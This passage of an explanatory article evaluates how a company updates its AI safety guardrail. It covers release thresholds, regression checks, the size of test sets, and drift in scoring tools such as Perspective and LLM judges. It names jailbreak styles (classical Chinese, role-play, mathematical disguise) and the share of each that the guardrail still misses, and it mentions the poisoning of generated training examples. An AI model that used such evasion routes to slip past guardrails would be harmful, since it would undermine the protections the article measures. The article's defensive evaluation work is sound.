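The first update scored 92.65, too low for release but high enough to correct instead of starting again. Correction raised the score to 96.65, and the update was released. The fifth update also needed correction before release, and the other four passed the first time.

The fifth version initially lost up to 2 points on earlier threats, and the corrective stage recovered most of that loss. The corrective stage also lowered F1 on mathematical disguises from 73.19 to 68.67. The rule did not cover this drop because mathematical disguises were not yet on the list of threats. The next update targeted them.

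No loss came near the 5-point limit, so these results show that retraining on everything preserved the old protections, but not that the limit would catch a bad update. The limit applies only to the change from one version to the next, so losses could add up over several updates. F1 on classical Chinese could have dropped by 5 points in each of the five later updates, from 96.65 to 71.65, without exceeding the limit. It actually fell only to 95.23 before recovering. A team could prevent such a decline by also comparing each version with the best earlier score, or by setting a minimum score for every old harm.

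Quite different guardrails can also have the same F1 of 95. If half the test items are harmful, a guardrail scores 95 if it catches every harmful item but blocks 10.5% of the harmless look-alikes, or if it catches 90.5% of the harmful items and blocks no harmless ones. A bank whose customers ask many innocent questions about money would much prefer the second, so the rule should have separate limits for recall and the false positive rate.

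Some of the tests are also small. The test for dangerous safety advice has 128 harmful and 56 harmless items because the threat was rare in live traffic. If the true recall is 95%, the margin of error with 128 harmful items is nearly 4 points, so the test can't reliably distinguish a version that meets the standard from one that falls slightly short.

Sangfor also tracked six public safety benchmarks. Average F1 rose slightly over the six updates, from 85.3 to 86.8, but the average alone would have hidden a 4-point drop on OpenAI's moderation benchmark after the gambling update. The next version recovered most of that loss.

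### Sixteen hours instead of forty

An update takes about 16 hours: 2 for staff to confirm the threat and prepare the evidence, 5 to generate examples, 3 to check and select them, and 6 to train the model on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The corrective stage adds about 8 hours. Doing the work by hand used to take Sangfor 40 to 90 hours per threat, mostly in repeated rounds of labelling, training and looking at failures.

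The new process takes between 18% and 60% of the time the old one did, depending on which cases one compares from the ranges Ming and colleagues report. They describe it as roughly a fifth. These figures leave out the time before anyone notices a threat and the final release review. The larger gain for staff is that each threat now needs about 2 hours of their work.

Between April and June 2026, 15 new threats needed an update, and the system closed 14 of them. The manual process had handled at most three or four a month, so the company handled roughly twice as many threats as before. The paper gives detailed scores only for the six threats above, which the researchers chose as representative.

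The one failure was a jailbreak written in a language with little training data. The models that generate Sangfor's examples are weak in such languages, so the examples were poor, and a second attempt failed too. Any team that relies on generated data can expect the same problem, and would need native speakers to write or at least check the examples.

### How far the results apply elsewhere

All six main tests come from one company's traffic and consist largely of harmful requests that Sangfor's guardrail had let through and harmless ones it had wrongly blocked, plus some harmless cases written by staff. A test made from a system's mistakes makes that system look worse than it is on ordinary traffic, so it exaggerates the improvement that follows. The high scores at release are also partly guaranteed, because versions that score below 95 can't ship under the rule. Using one set of examples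 to decide on release and another to report the result would be more convincing.

The researchers tested the guardrail against three jailbreak techniques, using attacks they took or rebuilt from published research. The test sets contain no harmless items, so precision is always 100% and F1 overstates the share of attacks the guardrail catches. That share, recall, is F1 / (2 − F1), with F1 as a fraction.

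| Published attack | F1, starting version | F1, after six updates | Recall, starting version | Recall, after six updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 74.8 | 94.0 | 60% | 89% |
| Role-play | 82.2 | 97.1 | 70% | 94% |
| Mathematical disguise | 71.5 | 92.4 | 56% | 86% |

The improvement extends beyond Sangfor's customers. But the final version still misses one in seven of the mathematical attacks, which is easy to overlook given its F1 of 92.4. These tests also can't show whether it blocks more harmless requests than before.

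The process also worked with other models. The researchers repeated all six updates on three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and each finished with a score above 95 on every threat. However, these experiments used the same company's data and tests.

Sangfor's system handles only single requests and single exchanges, because nearly all its customers' traffic takes that form. A chatbot that holds long conversations would need different examples, since a user can spread a harmful request over several messages that each look innocent. It would also need to be tested on long conversations, because the harm may appear only in the tenth message.

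Sangfor keeps staff confirmation partly to prevent poisoning. This check matters more in a fast system because 30 misleading examples could become 4,000 in an afternoon.

### When the scoring tool changes

A team can compare a guardrail's verdicts directly with human labels. A language model writes free text, so testing it usually requires another program to score its answers. If that program changes between two tests, the model can seem to improve or get worse without changing.

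This happened with Perspective, the Google classifier that supplied the toxicity scores for Goodtriever and many other systems. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) used it to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 text openings with published scores from 2020. Perspective now rated 11,676 openings as toxic, down from 21,744, although the text was the same. Many of the new scores were better. For example, the score for an opening about arthropods being invertebrate animals fell from 0.84 to 0.11. But even when an update improves the scores, they can't be compared with the old ones.

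The researchers also rescored the existing answers of 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark then about six months old. Scores changed for 13 models, which altered 24 places in the ranking. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd.

Methods for reducing toxicity had the same problem. The UDDIA method had a published expected maximum toxicity of 0.332, but its saved outputs scored 0.236 a few months later. When Pozzobon and colleagues tested Goodtriever, they therefore rescored the earlier methods' outputs with one version of Perspective. Goodtriever scored 0.22, slightly better than UDDIA's rescored 0.24. Goodtriever's lead would have looked more than five times as large if they had used UDDIA's published figure.

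Teams will not be able to rescore text with Perspective after 31 December 2026, when the service closes, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The announcement also says that Jigsaw, the Google unit responsible for Perspective, will not help users move to another tool. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) provides Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these scores to compare a new tool with Perspective on the same text, but not to score a new model's answers. A team that still relies on Perspective should score its saved outputs with both Perspective and the replacement before the service closes.

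Hartmann and colleagues recommend that new evaluations use human labels where possible, or classifiers with downloadable weights and clear version numbers. They also cite Talas and Hutchings (2023), who found that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation did not mention. A test that uses Perspective to score long answers could therefore miss any harm after that point.

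Other hosted tools change too. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service and warns developers that rules based on its scores may need recalibrating. A version with a fixed date makes scores easier to compare, but it can become outdated. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives test results only from September 2024 and none on newer datasets.

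Language models that serve as judges can change even faster. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, and by 8 October Google was automatically sending requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A team using Gemini 3.7 Flash as a judge would have been switched to a different model within eight weeks of its release, without changing any code.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports that when one version of the model Mistral Small replaced another as a judge of proposals, 59% of the top-30% selection changed, and the new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five such updates in essay marking and found that the changes in severity had no consistent direction, so a team can't correct for them with a fixed adjustment. Neither study concerns harmful content, but a release threshold based on a judge's scores is vulnerable to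 the same shifts.

A team can use saved answers to separate changes in the chatbot from changes in the judge. Suppose the judge rated 12% of the chatbot's answers as harmful in March and 8% in June, after updates to both. The team then gives the March answers to the June judge, which rates 7% of them as harmful.

| Answers | March judge | June judge |
|---|---|---|
| March chatbot | 12% | 7% |
| June chatbot | – | 8% |

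The apparent 4-point improvement combines a 5-point drop caused by the new judge with a 1-point rise caused by the chatbot, which has become slightly worse. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend keeping a control set to detect changes in scoring, and rescoring it whenever a benchmark adds a new model. If the control set's scores have changed, all the older results need rescoring too.

The control set should also have human labels, because a fixed judge can lose agreement with the intended human policy as users' behaviour or the policy changes. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this "judge drift". Rescoring the same answers with the same judge would not reveal it, but having people relabel a sample under the current rules would. The judge's instructions also need a version number. In *Who Drifted* (2026), an experiment on distinguishing changes in a system from changes in its judge, one of the simulated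 changes was a stricter prompt.

### What to test before release

Taken together, Sangfor's results and the history of Perspective suggest that a release test needs the following:

- Real examples of the new harm that played no part in training, in every language the system serves. Generated examples may share the weaknesses of the training data.
- Examples of every old harm, with a separate result for each, compared with the best earlier version as well as the last one.
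- Harmless look-alikes for each harm, and a sample of ordinary traffic.
- Labels that people have rechecked against the current rules.
- A fixed version of any scoring tool, with a control set to show whether it has changed.

Sangfor's starting guardrail caught 97% of harmful role-play but also blocked 67% of harmless role-play, so it would have looked excellent in a test without harmless look-alikes. These are easy to neglect because they pose no threat. A test also needs enough of them. If a guardrail wrongly blocks 1% of look-alikes, a test with n of them has a 0.99ⁿ chance of revealing no errors. That chance is 57% with the 56 harmless items in the safety-advice test. Reducing it to 5% takes about 300 look-alikes.

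A test set of look-alikes can't replace ordinary traffic, which covers far more subjects than anyone would think to include. Before a new version starts blocking anything, a team could run it alongside the old one for a day and have people read a sample of the conversations where the two give different results.

After a rule change, the old test labels can block a correct update. Sangfor's definition of gambling help includes calculating odds for particular games. Suppose a customer decides to allow this, and 60 of the 357 items labeled harmful in the gambling test are requests for such calculations. A guardrail that follows the new rule perfectly would flag the other 297 and none of the harmless items. Against the old labels, it would have a recall of 83% and an F1 of 90.8, almost 8 points below the shipped version's F1.

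Under the release rule, this would count as lost protection and start the corrective stage, which would train the guardrail on the old labels to flag the 60 requests again. The instructions for checking generated examples would cause the same problem, because Sangfor stores and reuses them when a threat returns. The team therefore has to revise the description of the harm, then the stored instructions, training labels and test labels, before it trains the new version.
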